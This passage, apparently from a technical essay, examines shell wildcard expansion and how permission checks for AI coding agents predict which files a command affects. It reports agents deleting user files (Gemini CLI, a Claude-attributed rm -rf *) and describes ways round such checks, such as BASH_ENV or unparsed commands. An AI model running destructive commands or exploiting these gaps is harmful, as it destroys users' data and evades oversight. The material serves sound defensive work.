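Naming a destination removes only part of the problem. Suppose the command is `mv *.log backup` and `backup` doesn't exist. With one match, `mv` renames the log to `backup`. With two, it stops with an error. A loop that moves the files one at a time avoids the error and loses data:

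```
for f in *.log; do mv "$f" backup; done
```

If the directory `backup` doesn't exist, a loop that moves each log there separately renames `a.log` to `backup` on the first pass, then replaces that file with `b.log` on the second. When the loop ends, only the last log remains, and it is named `backup`. GNU's `mv -t backup *.log` prevents this, and `-t` also works inside the loop, because it requires the destination to be an existing directory.

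Files were supposedly lost this way in a widely reported incident that the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move a folder's contents into a new folder on a Windows computer. By Gupta's account, the command to create the new folder failed, and the agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Gupta concluded that Windows had given each file the missing folder's name in turn, so that each overwrote the last. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* repeated this explanation.

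Gupta's explanation that the files were overwritten is probably wrong. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter said that `move` stops with an error when asked to move several files to a single file name. Another thought that it would create the missing folder. Neither behaviour would overwrite the files, so the wildcard doesn't explain how they disappeared, though they may well have. Gupta had used AI to help write the analysis and acknowledged knowing almost nothing about how the Windows command works.

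### Output redirected to a pattern

A pattern can also appear after `>`, which sends a program's output to a file and replaces anything already in it. Bash and zsh handle this differently:

| Matches for `*.log` | `echo done > *.log` in bash, defaults | The same command in zsh, defaults |
|---|---|---|
| none | creates a file named `*.log` | reports an error |
| one | replaces the contents of that file | replaces the contents of that file |
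| two | reports an "ambiguous redirect" and doesn't run `echo` | replaces the contents of both files |

In bash, the command is most dangerous when the pattern matches exactly one file. Testing it in a directory with two logs produces only an error, but if one log is later deleted, the same command overwrites the other. In zsh, the damage grows with the number of matches because the `MULTIOS` option, on by default, lets one redirection write to several files. In that shell, `: > *` empties every visible file in the directory.

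Setting `nullglob` changes the first row for bash. When nothing matches, no file name is left after `>`, so bash reports an ambiguous redirect instead of creating a file.

Under POSIX, a shell running a script must not expand wildcards in a redirection. On Debian, where `sh` is the dash shell, `echo done > *.log` in a script writes to a file named `*.log`, no matter how many files match. Bash follows the same rule for scripts in its POSIX mode. Changing the first line of a script from `#!/bin/bash` to `#!/bin/sh` can therefore change which file it overwrites.

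### Too many matches

A pattern can also match too many files for the program to start. Blake (2005), in *Re: ls*, mentions this limit among the known problems with filename expansion. For example, `rm *.jpg` in a directory with very many images fails with the message "Argument list too long" (mbedded.ninja, *rm (remove)*).

The limit comes from the operating system, not from `rm` as that page says. The system caps the total size of the arguments and environment variables that a new program can receive. On Linux, the cap is normally a quarter of the limit on the program's stack, a region of its memory. The stack limit is usually 8 MiB, so the cap is 2 MiB. A 20-character file name takes 29 bytes, including the byte that ends it and an 8-byte pointer to it, so roughly 72,000 such names fit. On macOS, the cap is 1 MiB.

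The limit depends on the length of the names as well as their number. In `rm logs/*.log`, every expanded name starts with `logs/`, so the command can fail where `cd logs && rm *.log` succeeds.

When the list is too long, `rm` never starts, and no files are deleted. The risk comes from the workaround an agent tries next. A `for` loop runs inside the shell and starts `rm` separately for each file, so the limit doesn't stop it. Another common workaround is `xargs`, which splits a long list of names into batches and runs the command once for each batch. This is fine for `rm`, but with `tar -cf logs.tar`, each batch overwrites the previous archive, so only the last batch of files remains.

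mbedded.ninja suggests using `find` instead, with `-maxdepth 1` to keep it out of subdirectories. For the logs, the command would be `find . -maxdepth 1 -name '*.log' -delete`. It looks equivalent to `rm *.log`, but `find` doesn't skip dotfiles when it matches names. In the example directory, `rm *.log` deletes `a.log` and `b.log`, while the `find` command also deletes `.cache.log`.

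## Can a check reproduce the shell's expansion?

A check can find the file names that `rm *.log` would act on by calling a library's pattern-matching function or by starting a real shell to print the matches. The shell is the better choice because libraries have their own rules for dotfiles, `**` and brackets. But its list is right only if that shell has the same version, options, directory and permissions as the one that will run the command, and starting a shell can run unapproved code.

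### Three libraries compared with bash

Python's documentation describes its `glob` module as following rules similar to the Unix shell's. The standard library of the Go language has a function called `filepath.Glob`, and many JavaScript programs use a package called `fast-glob`. With default settings, they give these results in the example directory:

| | bash | Python `glob` | Go `filepath.Glob` | JavaScript `fast-glob` |
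|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt`, `old` | as in bash | the same four, `.env`, `.cache.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt` |
| `*.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | as in bash | `a.log`, `b.log`, `.cache.log` | as in bash |
| `**/*.log` | `old/c.log` | as in bash | as in bash | `a.log`, `b.log`, `old/c.log` |
| Order | whole list, by locale | no fixed order | by byte value within each directory | no fixed order |
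| Unreadable directory | no match, no error | no match, no error | no match, no error | error |

By default, `fast-glob` leaves out directories. A check that uses it for `mv *` therefore misses `old`, the destination directory, and wrongly predicts an error.

Go's glob function has no special rule for dotfiles, so a check that uses it wrongly reports that `rm *` will delete `.env`. That is only a false alarm, but brackets can make the check list the wrong file. Go negates a bracket only with `^`, so it reads `[!a].log` as `!.log` or `a.log`. In a directory containing `a.log` and `b.log`, it reports `a.log`, while `rm [!a].log` in bash deletes `b.log`. Python negates only with `!`, so it makes the same mistake with `[^a].log`. Neither supports `[[:lower:]]`, so both find nothing for `[[:lower:]].log`, which matches both files in bash.

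The order of the matches can matter too. Suppose two directories, `run` and `run-2`, each contain a file `x.log`, and an agent runs `cp */x.log`. Bash sorts the complete paths. In the C locale a hyphen comes before a slash, so the command becomes `cp run-2/x.log run/x.log` and overwrites the file in `run`. Go sorts the directory names before it looks inside them, which puts `run` first. A check that relies on Go's order would predict that the command overwrites the file in `run-2` instead.

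Python's `**` searches subdirectories only if the program passes `recursive=True`. It then also follows symbolic links, whereas bash's `globstar` stopped following links to directories in version 4.3. If a project contains a link to a shared folder, Python can list files that bash would leave out. Python can also list a file twice when a pattern contains more than one `**`, which would make a count of matches too high.

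Like bash, Go reports no error when it can't read a directory, so a check can't tell an empty result from a failed search. The Go package `doublestar` also ignores read errors by default, but Debian's copy of its source file *glob.go* describes an option that makes it stop on them. A check should turn that option on, because if it lacks a permission that the command will have, an error is much more useful than an empty list.

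These functions also perform only one stage of the shell's expansion. Python's doesn't expand `~` or variables, so a check that passes it `~/*.log` searches for a directory literally named `~`. A developer could correct each difference, but would then have to maintain a second version of bash's rules for every release. A library is good enough for showing a user roughly which files a pattern matches, but it is a weak basis for allowing a deletion without asking the user.

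### Asking a shell to print the list

In bash, this command prints the match list for `*.log` without touching the files:

```
printf '%s\0' *.log
```

Bash expands the pattern and passes the names to `printf`, which prints each one followed by a zero byte. A file name can contain a line break but never a zero byte, so the check can separate the names reliably. `printf` is built into bash, so the operating system's limit on the length of an argument list does not apply. If nothing matches, bash by default leaves `*.log` unexpanded and `printf` prints it as if it were a name, so the check has to test whether a file with that exact name exists.

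This works for a single pattern. It is tempting to put `printf '%s\0'` in front of the agent's whole command, so that bash deals with variables, quotation marks and everything else. But bash carries out parts of a command while it expands it:

| Command from the agent | What happens with `printf '%s\0'` in front |
|---|---|
| `rm $(make clean)` | bash runs `make clean` to get its output |
| `rm *.tmp; rm *.log` | bash prints the words of the first command and runs the second |
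| `sort *.log > notes.txt` | bash replaces the contents of `notes.txt` with the printed words |
| `cat <(make clean)` | bash starts `make clean` and prints the name of a channel to its output |

In zsh, even a single pattern can run code through the `e` qualifier. With `-n`, Bash reads a command without expanding or running it, so this option can only check the syntax.

The check therefore needs a shell syntax parser to take the command apart, so that it passes the shell only words made of ordinary characters and wildcards. It also needs a rule for commands the parser can't handle. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

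### Where the settings come from

The shell that prints the list also has to match the shell that will run the command. The version determines which options exist. For instance, `failglob` needs bash 3.0 or later, according to O'Reilly's *shopt options*. In zsh, `**.log` matches only files in the current directory by default, but the `GLOB_STAR_SHORT` option makes it search subdirectories too, according to the Zsh manual.

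Options can also come from places that the command's text doesn't show. GNU's *Bash Variables* describes several:

| Source | When it takes effect | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `BASHOPTS` and `SHELLOPTS` in the environment | before bash reads any startup file | turns on options such as `dotglob` or `noglob` |
| `POSIXLY_CORRECT` in the environment | before bash reads any startup file | turns on POSIX mode |
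| `BASH_ENV` in the environment | when bash starts non-interactively | any setting, through a file of commands |
| `GLOBIGNORE`, `GLOBSORT` and the locale variables | when bash expands a pattern | which names match, and their order |
| Earlier commands in the same shell | until another command changes them | options, variables and the current directory |

The environment is the set of variables that a program passes to the programs it starts. If someone exports `BASHOPTS` in a terminal where `dotglob` is on and then starts an agent there, every bash that the agent's harness starts with that environment also has `dotglob` on. A command can also set `BASHOPTS` itself. For example, `env BASHOPTS=dotglob bash -c 'rm *'` starts a new bash with `dotglob` on and deletes `.env`.

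`BASH_ENV` is riskier because it holds the name of a file that bash runs as it starts. A check that starts bash to expand `*.log` runs that file first. If an agent can edit the file, it can make the check run its code, possibly outside the restrictions that apply to the agent's own commands.

The `-p` option prevents this. According to GNU, bash started with `-p` reads no startup files and ignores `SHELLOPTS`, `BASHOPTS` and `GLOBIGNORE` from the environment. But a checking shell started this way may print a different list from the real shell's. The simplest solution is for the harness to start both shells with `-p`, so that neither inherits these settings. Both still take their locale from the environment, and it has to be the same for each.

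Some harnesses keep one shell open for a whole session, so an option set by an earlier command still applies. The check can run `shopt -p` in that session, which, according to GNU, prints the current options in a form that another bash can read. The output doesn't include the current directory or the variables, so the check has to copy those separately.

Bash also lets a check run inside the session. A `DEBUG` trap is a command that bash runs before every simple command, and with the `extdebug` option on, bash skips the simple command if the trap returns an error. The trap has the session's options, variables and directory. In `cd old && rm *.log`, it runs again after the `cd`, so it expands `*.log` in `old`, as the shell will. This seems the most faithful method in bash. The trap still expands the pattern separately from the shell, and the check would have to refuse any command that removes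 the trap or turns off `extdebug`.

The check also needs the same permissions and view of the files as the shell that expands the pattern. In `sudo rm *.log`, the user's own shell expands the pattern before `sudo` starts `rm` as administrator, but in `sudo sh -c 'rm *.log'`, a shell with administrator rights expands it. If the user can't read the directory, a check running as that user finds no files for either command, but the second command deletes the logs.

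Many harnesses run commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own set of files. A check outside the container may search a directory with the same path but different contents. For `ssh server 'rm *'`, the files and the shell are on another computer. Bash there may read the remote user's `.bashrc`, which it loads when it detects that a remote login service started it.

### The cost of a short pattern

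The pattern `/*/*/*/*/*` has ten characters. Suppose that the top directory of a disk contains 20 subdirectories, that each of them contains 20 more, and so on for five levels. To expand the pattern, a shell reads the top directory, then 20 directories, then 400, 8,000 and 160,000:

1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421 directory reads

The result is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, matches. If each read takes a tenth of a millisecond, the expansion takes about 17 seconds. On a network disk that needs a millisecond per read, it takes nearly three minutes. Adding one more `/*` multiplies the matches by 20, to 64 million.

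At 40 bytes per path, the 3.2 million names alone take up 128 MB, far above the usual 2 MiB limit on Linux, so `rm` would never start. The check would have expanded the wildcard for a command that can't run, and if it allowed the command, the shell would repeat the expansion before failing.

Python's documentation warns that `**` in a large directory tree may take "an inordinate amount of time". A check therefore needs limits on both time and the number of matches. If it reaches either limit, it should treat the result as unknown and ask or refuse, because a truncated list looks the same as a complete one.

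Patterns have also crashed or stalled the programs that process them. Go's glob function calls itself once for each directory level in a pattern, and until 2022 a pattern with enough slashes could exhaust the stack (CVE-2022-30632). Go now rejects patterns that reach 10,000 levels. An older flaw, CVE-2010-2632, let users with an account on some file servers exhaust the server's memory with patterns that matched nothing. In the JavaScript matcher `minimatch`, CVE-2022-3517 made certain patterns extremely slow to process, even with no directory to read. A check can fail in the same ways, so the harness must not treat a missing answer as permission.

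Looking up a name can also have effects outside the computer. On macOS and Linux, the directory `/net` can be set up so that opening `/net/fileserver` connects to a computer called `fileserver` and mounts its files. On Windows, opening a path such as `\\server\share` also connects to another computer, and Anthropic warns that this can send the user's credentials to that server. If a check expands `/net/fileserver/*.log` to decide whether a command is safe, it makes the connection before it decides. The check should look for such paths in the command's text and prompt the user before expanding them. Recent versions of Claude Code prompt the user before their file-reading tools open a network path, even if the user has set a rule that allows the read.

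### Jing's gate

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a check that expands commands before evaluating them. One component, the realiser, turns a command's text into a record of the program, its arguments, the files they refer to and each file's disk zone. A second component, the gate, applies seven rules to the record and returns allow, ask or deny.

The realiser marks pipelines, command substitutions and other constructs as undecidable if it can't list their results in advance. It splits a line at semicolons and line breaks, and the gate checks each command separately. If the gate denies one command, it denies the whole line. Variables don't carry over between these checks, so for `p='*.log'; rm $p` the gate can't reliably connect the pattern with the deletion.

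The record also contains an expansion count, the number of targets that expansion added to the command. If `*.log` matches only `a.log`, expansion adds no targets, and the record for `rm *.log` is the same as the record for `rm a.log`. The same happens with a variable that stands for one file. Jing explains that the evidence of a wildcard or variable is gone once the shell has expanded it.

This usually makes little difference, because a separate rule in the gate sends commands that act on several files for review. The count alone decides the outcome only when the pattern in a `cp` or `mv` command expands to exactly two names, which look like an ordinary source and destination, as with `cp *.log` in the example directory. A check could catch this case by recording, before expansion, whether the command contained an active wildcard.

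Jing also found a more serious fault. The realiser used `bash -c` to expand commands, but the code around it ignored the error that bash returned when a command had invalid syntax. The realiser then passed on an empty list of arguments, and the gate allowed the command because the list contained no files. Jing changed the code to report the failure, so the gate refused the command instead. In an audit of older test commands, the number wrongly allowed fell from 42 to 30 over the series of changes that included this one.

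A similar fault appeared when Jing relaxed a rule that sent every command without a file target to a person. One test command was a recursive deletion whose quoted argument ended in a space. The realiser failed to extract the target, so the gate allowed the deletion under the relaxed rule. The old rule had caught such failures by accident. In both cases the check took an empty list to mean the command was harmless, and any check that expands patterns can make the same mistake.

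The test results depended on which files existed. Jing made 50 changes to the gate's code, one at a time, to see whether the test cases would detect them. They detected 46 (92.0%). One of the four missed changes removed the expansion count from the gate's decision. When Jing deleted one decoy file from the test directory, the tests detected one more change, raising the score to 94.0%. Jing doesn't state the file's role, but its deletion probably reduced a test pattern's matches from three to two, the only number for which the count matters.

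On another occasion, the gate wrongly allowed two commands out of 61 that it had previously judged correctly, after an earlier run had altered the test disk. Jing at first reported a related failure as a defect in the gate. It seems clear that a test result for this kind of check means little without a record of the files present.

The tests covered several sets of commands:

| Set | Size | Result |
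|---|---|---|
| Fixed table of cases | 61 | all correct, in two rounds |
| Tables that each test one mechanism | 78 rows in six tables | exposed faults in the tests and in the realiser's input |
| Commands from an earlier Windows benchmark | 216 of 313 had a Linux form | 132 denied, 41 sent for review, 43 allowed |
| Commands run with and without the gate | 65 | harmful effects fell from 25 to none, with all 8 harmless commands allowed |

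The Windows benchmark comes from Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), which also introduced the gate's one-use approvals. The gate wrongly allowed 30 of the 216 commands that had a Linux form. Jing attributes 20 of those to errors in translating the commands and 10 to differences in how Windows and Linux protect files.

For the 65 commands, the harness had to give the gate each script's contents, because `bash payload.sh` contains none of the patterns inside the script. It also had to set the gate's working directory to the one where the script would run.

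The drop from 25 harmful effects to none shows that this approach can work on a real machine, but not how often it would fail on the commands agents write every day. Jing alone wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate faults, and acknowledges that they may share a blind spot. The sets are also small, and few of the cases depend on wildcards.

### Zsh's question before `rm *`

Zsh has had its own check for decades. *EXT2_UNRM_FL* (Giannetti, 1999) gives an example with a classic mistake, a stray space in `rm fred *`. Zsh prompted the user to confirm deleting all the files in the directory, and the user answered no.

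The check has to run before expansion. Schaefer (2014), in *Is there a RM_TILDE_WAIT?*, explained that zsh tests the command line while the `*` is still in it. A user can write a shell function named `rm` that inspects its arguments, but the function receives only the file names, which don't show whether they came from a pattern.

Zsh prompts for confirmation when an argument to `rm` is `*` or a path ending in `/*`. It therefore prompts for `rm *` and `rm **/*`, but not for `rm *.log`, however many files match. Amm, a zsh user, raised the case of typing `rm **` by mistake. Zsh doesn't prompt for that either, even though `**` matches the same files as `*` by default.

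For many years the question didn't say how many files were at stake. In February 2016 Peter Stephenson, one of zsh's developers, proposed adding a count to help users notice when something had gone badly wrong. Zsh got the number by reading the directory separately, not by expanding the pattern, and to save time it stops counting at 100. The separate count soon turned out to be wrong in several ways:

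- Shahaf (2017), in *RM_STAR warning counts files as though DOT_GLOB is set*, forwarded a report about a directory that held `foo` and `.bar`. Zsh asked about two files and deleted one, because the count included the dotfile and the pattern didn't.
- With `GLOB_DOTS` on, according to the bug report *`rm *` count is incorrect with `setopt GLOB_DOTS`*, zsh asked about four files in a directory that held two. It had counted the entries `.` and `..`.
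- Jonas, in *incorrect warning when I type rm /*, typed `rm /*` instead of `rm ./*` while in a downloads folder. Zsh asked about the four files in that folder. When Jonas answered yes, `rm` tried to delete the files in the top directory of the disk.

Shahaf (2020) fixed the last of these, so the question names the right directory. The mistakes are good evidence against writing separate code to imitate the shell's expansion, because Zsh's developers had the shell's own code, its live settings and the right directory, and their count still didn't match what `rm *` deleted.

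The zsh developers had already decided not to rely on the file count. Schaefer (2017) pointed out that the count could be zero and another program could create a file before `rm *` ran. According to a reply in the same discussion, the developers accepted a wrong count as long as zsh always asked for confirmation, even when it had found no files. Zsh uses the text of the command to decide whether to ask, and shows the count only to inform the user.

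A confirmation question doesn't help much if people answer it without reading it. Zsh's `RM_STAR_WAIT` option makes the user wait ten seconds before answering. *rmstarwait doesn't work for me* (zzapper, 2005) quotes a description that traces the option to someone who ran `rm *` in their home directory with `GLOB_DOTS` on and typed `y` by reflex.

A user whose zsh has always asked before `rm *` can't expect it to ask when an agent runs the same command, because harnesses usually start shells without a terminal. Before asking, zsh checks whether the shell has a terminal to print on, and if it doesn't, zsh lets the command go ahead. An old patch, *Fix for segmentation fault on "rm *" with #401111*, applied the same policy to subshells that can't prompt, so `rm` always runs there. Letting the command run is a reasonable default for scripts, which would otherwise stop and wait for an answer.

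## What can a check decide without expanding the pattern?

Suppose an agent runs `rm build/tmp/*.o` to delete files left over from compiling a program. A check can tell where those files are without reading the directory. The shell compares `*.o` only with the names in `build/tmp`, and a file name can't contain a slash, so every match is directly in `build/tmp`. If the user lets the agent delete anything in that directory, the check can allow the command no matter which files are there.

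A pattern's literal prefix is the directory part before its first wildcard, here `build/tmp/`. Every match is under that directory, and this stays true when the files change. If a compiler writes another `.o` file just after the check runs, a list of matches will be out of date, but the new file will still be in `build/tmp`.

Most settings that make a match list hard to predict don't matter here. `dotglob`, letter ranges and `GLOBSORT` affect which names match, or their order, but not which directory they come from. If nothing matches, bash by default passes `build/tmp/*.o` to `rm` unchanged, which is also a path in `build/tmp`. No match can look like an option, because every match starts with `build/`.

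The literal prefix limits the arguments the shell passes to a program, but not always the files the program affects. `rm` and `touch` act only on the files they receive, but `sh build/tmp/*.sh` runs a script that can change files anywhere. An unmatched pattern can also make `git clean` clean the whole current directory, or make `git rm` search the subdirectories of `build/tmp`. The check therefore needs a list of programs that act only on their arguments, and the user's rule should cover everything below the directory.

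### Patterns that leave the directory

The pattern `build/*/../../*` has the literal prefix `build/`, but it can match files outside `build`. If `build` contains a directory called `tmp`, then `build/tmp/../../` leads to the project directory, and the last asterisk matches every visible file there. `rm` would receive names such as `build/tmp/../../notes.txt`, which is the project's own `notes.txt`. A check could count the levels up and down, but few commands have a good reason to go up after a wildcard, so asking the user is simpler.

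A `..` can also appear in a path without anyone typing it. In bash before 5.2, which Macs still supply, `.*` matches the parent directory, so `rm build/.*/*` expands to names such as `build/../notes.txt`. `rm` refuses to delete `..` itself, but it doesn't reject this path, because the last part is an ordinary file name. A check can find such patterns without reading a directory by testing whether `..` matches any part that starts with a dot and contains a wildcard. It matches `.*` and `.?`, but not `.*.log`.

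Symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to another location, are harder to rule out. Suppose `build/cache` is a link to a folder of shared libraries elsewhere on the disk. In `rm build/*/*.o`, the shell expands the pattern to names such as `build/cache/x.o`, and `rm` deletes files from the shared folder, which a check can't predict from the command's text alone.

When the link is the last part of a match, the result depends on the program. `rm build/tmp/*` deletes a link and leaves the file it points to, but `chmod 600 build/tmp/*` changes the permissions of that file.

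The literal prefix may contain a link, so the check should get the directory's real location from the operating system before comparing it with a rule. Simplifying the path as text can give the wrong directory. For example, `build/../*.log` simplifies to `*.log` in the current directory, but if `build` is a link to `/srv/shared/build`, the pattern matches files in `/srv/shared`.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the file it resolves to when the agent uses Claude Code's own file tools. An allow rule applies only if both match it, and a deny rule applies if either does. The same test would work for the literal prefix of a wildcard pattern.

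Zsh adds two more exceptions. With `CASE_GLOB` off, `build/tmp/*.o` can also match files in a separate directory named `Build/tmp`, and the `e` qualifier can replace a matched name with any other text.

With these exceptions, the whole test looks like this:

1. Expand any braces, which requires no files. `{build,src}/*.o` becomes two patterns, each with its own literal prefix.
2. Ask the user if the prefix contains a variable or command substitution whose value the check doesn't know.
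3. Ask if a `..` follows the first wildcard, if a part could match `..`, or if the pattern uses `extglob` operators or zsh qualifiers.
4. Ask if a wildcard appears before the last slash, or if the program follows links, unless the check has looked for links in the directories concerned.
5. Find the real location of the prefix and compare it with the user's rules.

Because of the fourth step, the argument works best for a common, simple kind of command, `rm` with a wildcard only in the last part of the path.

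### Which files, and how many?

In the example directory, `rm *.log` deletes two logs and `rm *` also deletes `notes.txt`. Both patterns have the same literal prefix, the current directory, so a check that uses only the prefix has to treat them alike. It can't determine whether `build/tmp/*` matches no files or forty thousand, or whether a matching file is the only copy of something. It also can't determine whether `mv build/tmp/*.o` will stop with an error or overwrite one file with another.

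Relying on the prefix can also make a check far too cautious. Suppose an agent runs `rm -f **/*.pyc` in zsh from the top directory of a project to delete compiled Python files. The pattern starts with a wildcard, so its literal prefix is empty, and the check has to assume that the command could delete anything in the project, including the source code and the `.env` file. Few users would let an agent do that, so the check would interrupt them, even though Python recreates the compiled files when it needs them.

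A check can use the text after the wildcard to narrow down which files could match. Every match of `**/*.pyc` ends in `.pyc`, so a user could allow the deletion of files with that ending anywhere in the project. Symbolic links can still lead outside the project, but the check no longer has to treat the source code as at risk.

A check can also compare the pattern with a list of protected names. `*.log` can't match `.env` in any directory, because `.env` doesn't end in `.log`. `*` can match `.env` if `dotglob` is on, so the check should assume that it is on and that matching ignores case. This comparison can rule out a protected file, but it can't establish that the file is among the matches, because the file may not exist. It also covers only the files that someone has listed.

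### What the agents document

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Zed and OpenCode publicly document their rules for shell commands. All five base these rules on the command as written, but they treat wildcards quite differently.

Claude Code checks the program's options. It runs `wc -l src/*.py` without a prompt, but `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` normally need approval if the command contains an unquoted pattern. Claude Code can make this distinction without knowing what is in the directory, because a command that can only read files won't damage them, however many names it receives.

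Claude Code requires approval for a redirection target that contains a wildcard. This seems clearly right for output, since `echo done > *.log` in bash overwrites a file only when the pattern matches exactly one. For input, Claude Code asks for approval even if an allow rule covers the target. It also asks when a relative input path follows a `cd` in the same command, because the location a relative path refers to, like that of a relative literal prefix, depends on the current directory.

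OpenAI's agent, Codex, is stricter about wildcards. Its rules decide what can run outside its sandbox by comparing a command's arguments with a list of literal words. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`. If the line contains `*` or `?`, Codex leaves it whole and applies the rules to a single call to `bash`. An allow rule for `ls` therefore doesn't approve `ls *.ts`, because the list that Codex compares starts with `bash`. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, but it means Codex treats a harmless listing like any other complex script.

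Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* explains that a rule in Gemini CLI can match either the start of a command's text or a regular expression, a more general notation for text patterns. On systems other than Windows, Gemini CLI then runs the command with `bash -c`, and bash expands any wildcards. The example rule in Google's *Policy engine* denies every command that starts with `rm -rf`, whatever the path, so it blocks both `rm -rf build/tmp/*` and `rm -rf /`.

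Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, checks the path. Zed's *Tool Permissions* lists deletions that no setting can allow, such as `rm -rf /*`, `rm -rf ~/*`, `rm -rf ./*` and `rm -rf ../*`. These rules apply to the pattern itself, so Zed refuses `rm -rf ./*` even in an empty directory.

Feldman's *Strengthen hardcoded rm security rules and add path normalization* describes how Zed prepares the command. Zed splits an `rm` with several paths into one command per path, so `rm -rf /tmp /` becomes `rm -rf /tmp` and `rm -rf /`, and it refuses the original because of the second. It also simplifies `.` and `..` in each path, which turns `/tmp/../../` into `/`. The code does this without touching the file system, so it is quick and repeatable but can't account for links. Zed tests both the original and the simplified command against its built-in rules.

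OpenCode comes closest to using a literal prefix. Its *Permissions* describes a scanner that infers which directories a shell command uses. OpenCode checks any directories outside the project against the user's rules before it checks the command's text. *Permissions* calls this inference best-effort and doesn't specify what happens when a directory name contains a wildcard. By default, OpenCode allows outside directories and nearly every other action, so the inference stops a command only if the user has added a rule.

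Anthropic recommends a sandbox for protection that doesn't depend on the command's text. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can reach while it runs. If the sandbox lets `rm` change files only inside the project, neither `..` nor a link can make it delete files outside the project. But `rm *` in the project directory can still delete `notes.txt`.

### An asterisk in a rule is not the shell's asterisk

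A permission rule can contain the same characters as a command and match different files. The table shows how several tools would treat the text `build/*.o`:

| Where the text appears | Meaning of the asterisk | Covers `build/a.o`? | Covers `build/tmp/a.o`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | any characters within one file name | yes | no |
| Claude Code rule for editing files | any characters within one part of a path | yes | no |
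| OpenCode rule for editing files | any characters, including `/` | yes | yes |
| Claude Code or OpenCode shell rule, after `rm` | any text in the command | yes | yes |
| Regular expression in Zed or Gemini CLI | repeats the character before it, here `/` | no | no |
| Codex rule | an ordinary asterisk | no | no |

In the regular expression, the dot also stands for any character, so `build/*.o` matches text such as `build/to` but neither of the two object files. The regular expression equivalent to the shell's pattern is `build/[^/]*\.o`.

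This confusion extends beyond agents. *An Empirical Analysis of the Glob Ecosystem* (2026) collected 62,713 different patterns from 1,966 software projects. It reports that implementations vary significantly between languages and that the same pattern can behave differently on different platforms.

In Claude Code, a rule with no asterisk matches only the command as written, so `Bash(find build -type f -delete)` approves only that deletion. If a user copies `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` into a rule, Claude Code treats the command's asterisk as the rule's own wildcard, so the rule no longer counts as exact. Claude Code doesn't let a wildcard rule approve `find` with `-delete`, so it continues to prompt. The user can approve the command each time or write a hook, a program of their own that makes the decision.

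Claude Code avoids this problem for file paths. When a user permanently approves a path that contains `*` or `[`, Claude Code escapes those characters in the saved rule, so the rule matches only that path. A similar escape for shell rules would let a user approve the text of a command that contains a wildcard, but the wildcard could still match different files each time the command runs.

### How static analysers represent a pattern

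A static analyser examines a program without running it. Some analysers for shell scripts use symbolic execution, which follows the script's steps with unknown values in place of actual file names and inputs. These analysers need a specification of each command that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For `rm`, the path must exist beforehand and be gone afterwards.

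*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) generates specifications for one such analyser, Shseer, by running commands in an isolated environment and recording what they do. For `rm` alone, it produces 8,749,056 combinations of options, arguments and file states. Caruca treats the arguments of `rm` as paths that the shell has already expanded. For a line such as `rm -rf dist/*`, from the paper's example script, the specification describes the effect of deleting each path, but Shseer has to represent the unknown list of paths in some other way.

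SaSh, a newer analyser from several of the same researchers, handles wildcards without reading the directory. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe it in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. It reduces the result of an expansion to its known beginning, its known ending and a range for the number of words. It replaces a wildcard with an unknown value that stands for at least one word, since an unmatched pattern stays in the command. That assumption holds for `sh` and for bash's defaults, but not for bash with `nullglob` on.

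Their main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a games platform. The script tried to change to its own directory and stored the result in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. Several hundred lines later it ran:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

SaSh analyses the bug in four steps:

1. It follows two versions of the script, one in which the change of directory succeeds and one in which it fails.
2. In the second version, the command that should print the directory never runs, so `STEAMROOT` is empty.
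3. The argument of `rm` then consists of a slash followed by an unknown value, and the specification of `rm` marks the matching paths as deleted.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, finds that this conflicts with the requirement to keep critical paths. SaSh reports that the script may delete `/*`.

The analyser needed only the literal prefix, `/`, to warn of the danger. It took 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script, and it no longer gave the warning once the script checked that the variable wasn't empty. ShellCheck, which looks for suspicious text, gave the same warning with and without that check. Narsipur argues in *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* that an analyser should test whether a script deletes the root directory, not whether `rm` receives text of the form `$var/*`.

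SaSh can also find some overwrites when the file names are unknown. In one test, a script used `find` and `xargs` to move many files to the same destination. SaSh treats `xargs` as a loop and analyzes three iterations. If the destination isn't an existing directory, the second move replaces the file from the first, and SaSh warns about that condition. This is the same error as in the loop that moves each log to a missing `backup` directory.

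SaSh can't identify which files a pattern matches, however. It tracks `"$STEAMROOT/"*` as one path, and it models the file system as a flat list of paths, without recording which files are inside which directories. It therefore can't report that `rm *.log` will delete `a.log` and `b.log`.

On 61 real programs with 116 known bugs, SaSh found 115 and gave no false warnings about the corrected versions. ShellCheck found 42. SaSh took 0.07 seconds to analyse one of the programs, a build cleanup attributed to Claude in which a failed `cd` led to `rm -rf *` running in the wrong directory. Lazarek and colleagues used these same programs to derive the kinds of bug that SaSh looks for, so the score probably overstates its performance. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, which is better evidence. The projects' maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

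These results don't make SaSh suitable for deciding which commands to allow. To avoid constant warnings, it assumes that commands work unless the script tests for failure, and that a command without a specification has no effect. The one bug it missed was in a Debian installation script that deleted a directory the user had named, which SaSh doesn't normally count as an error. Similarly, an agent's `rm notes.txt` is a correct command, but the user may not want it to run.

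A check that gives permission needs an analyser that errs in the other direction. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes one for the scripts in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for an agent. It represents each path as a regular expression and estimates the largest set of effects that a script could have. The script passes only if

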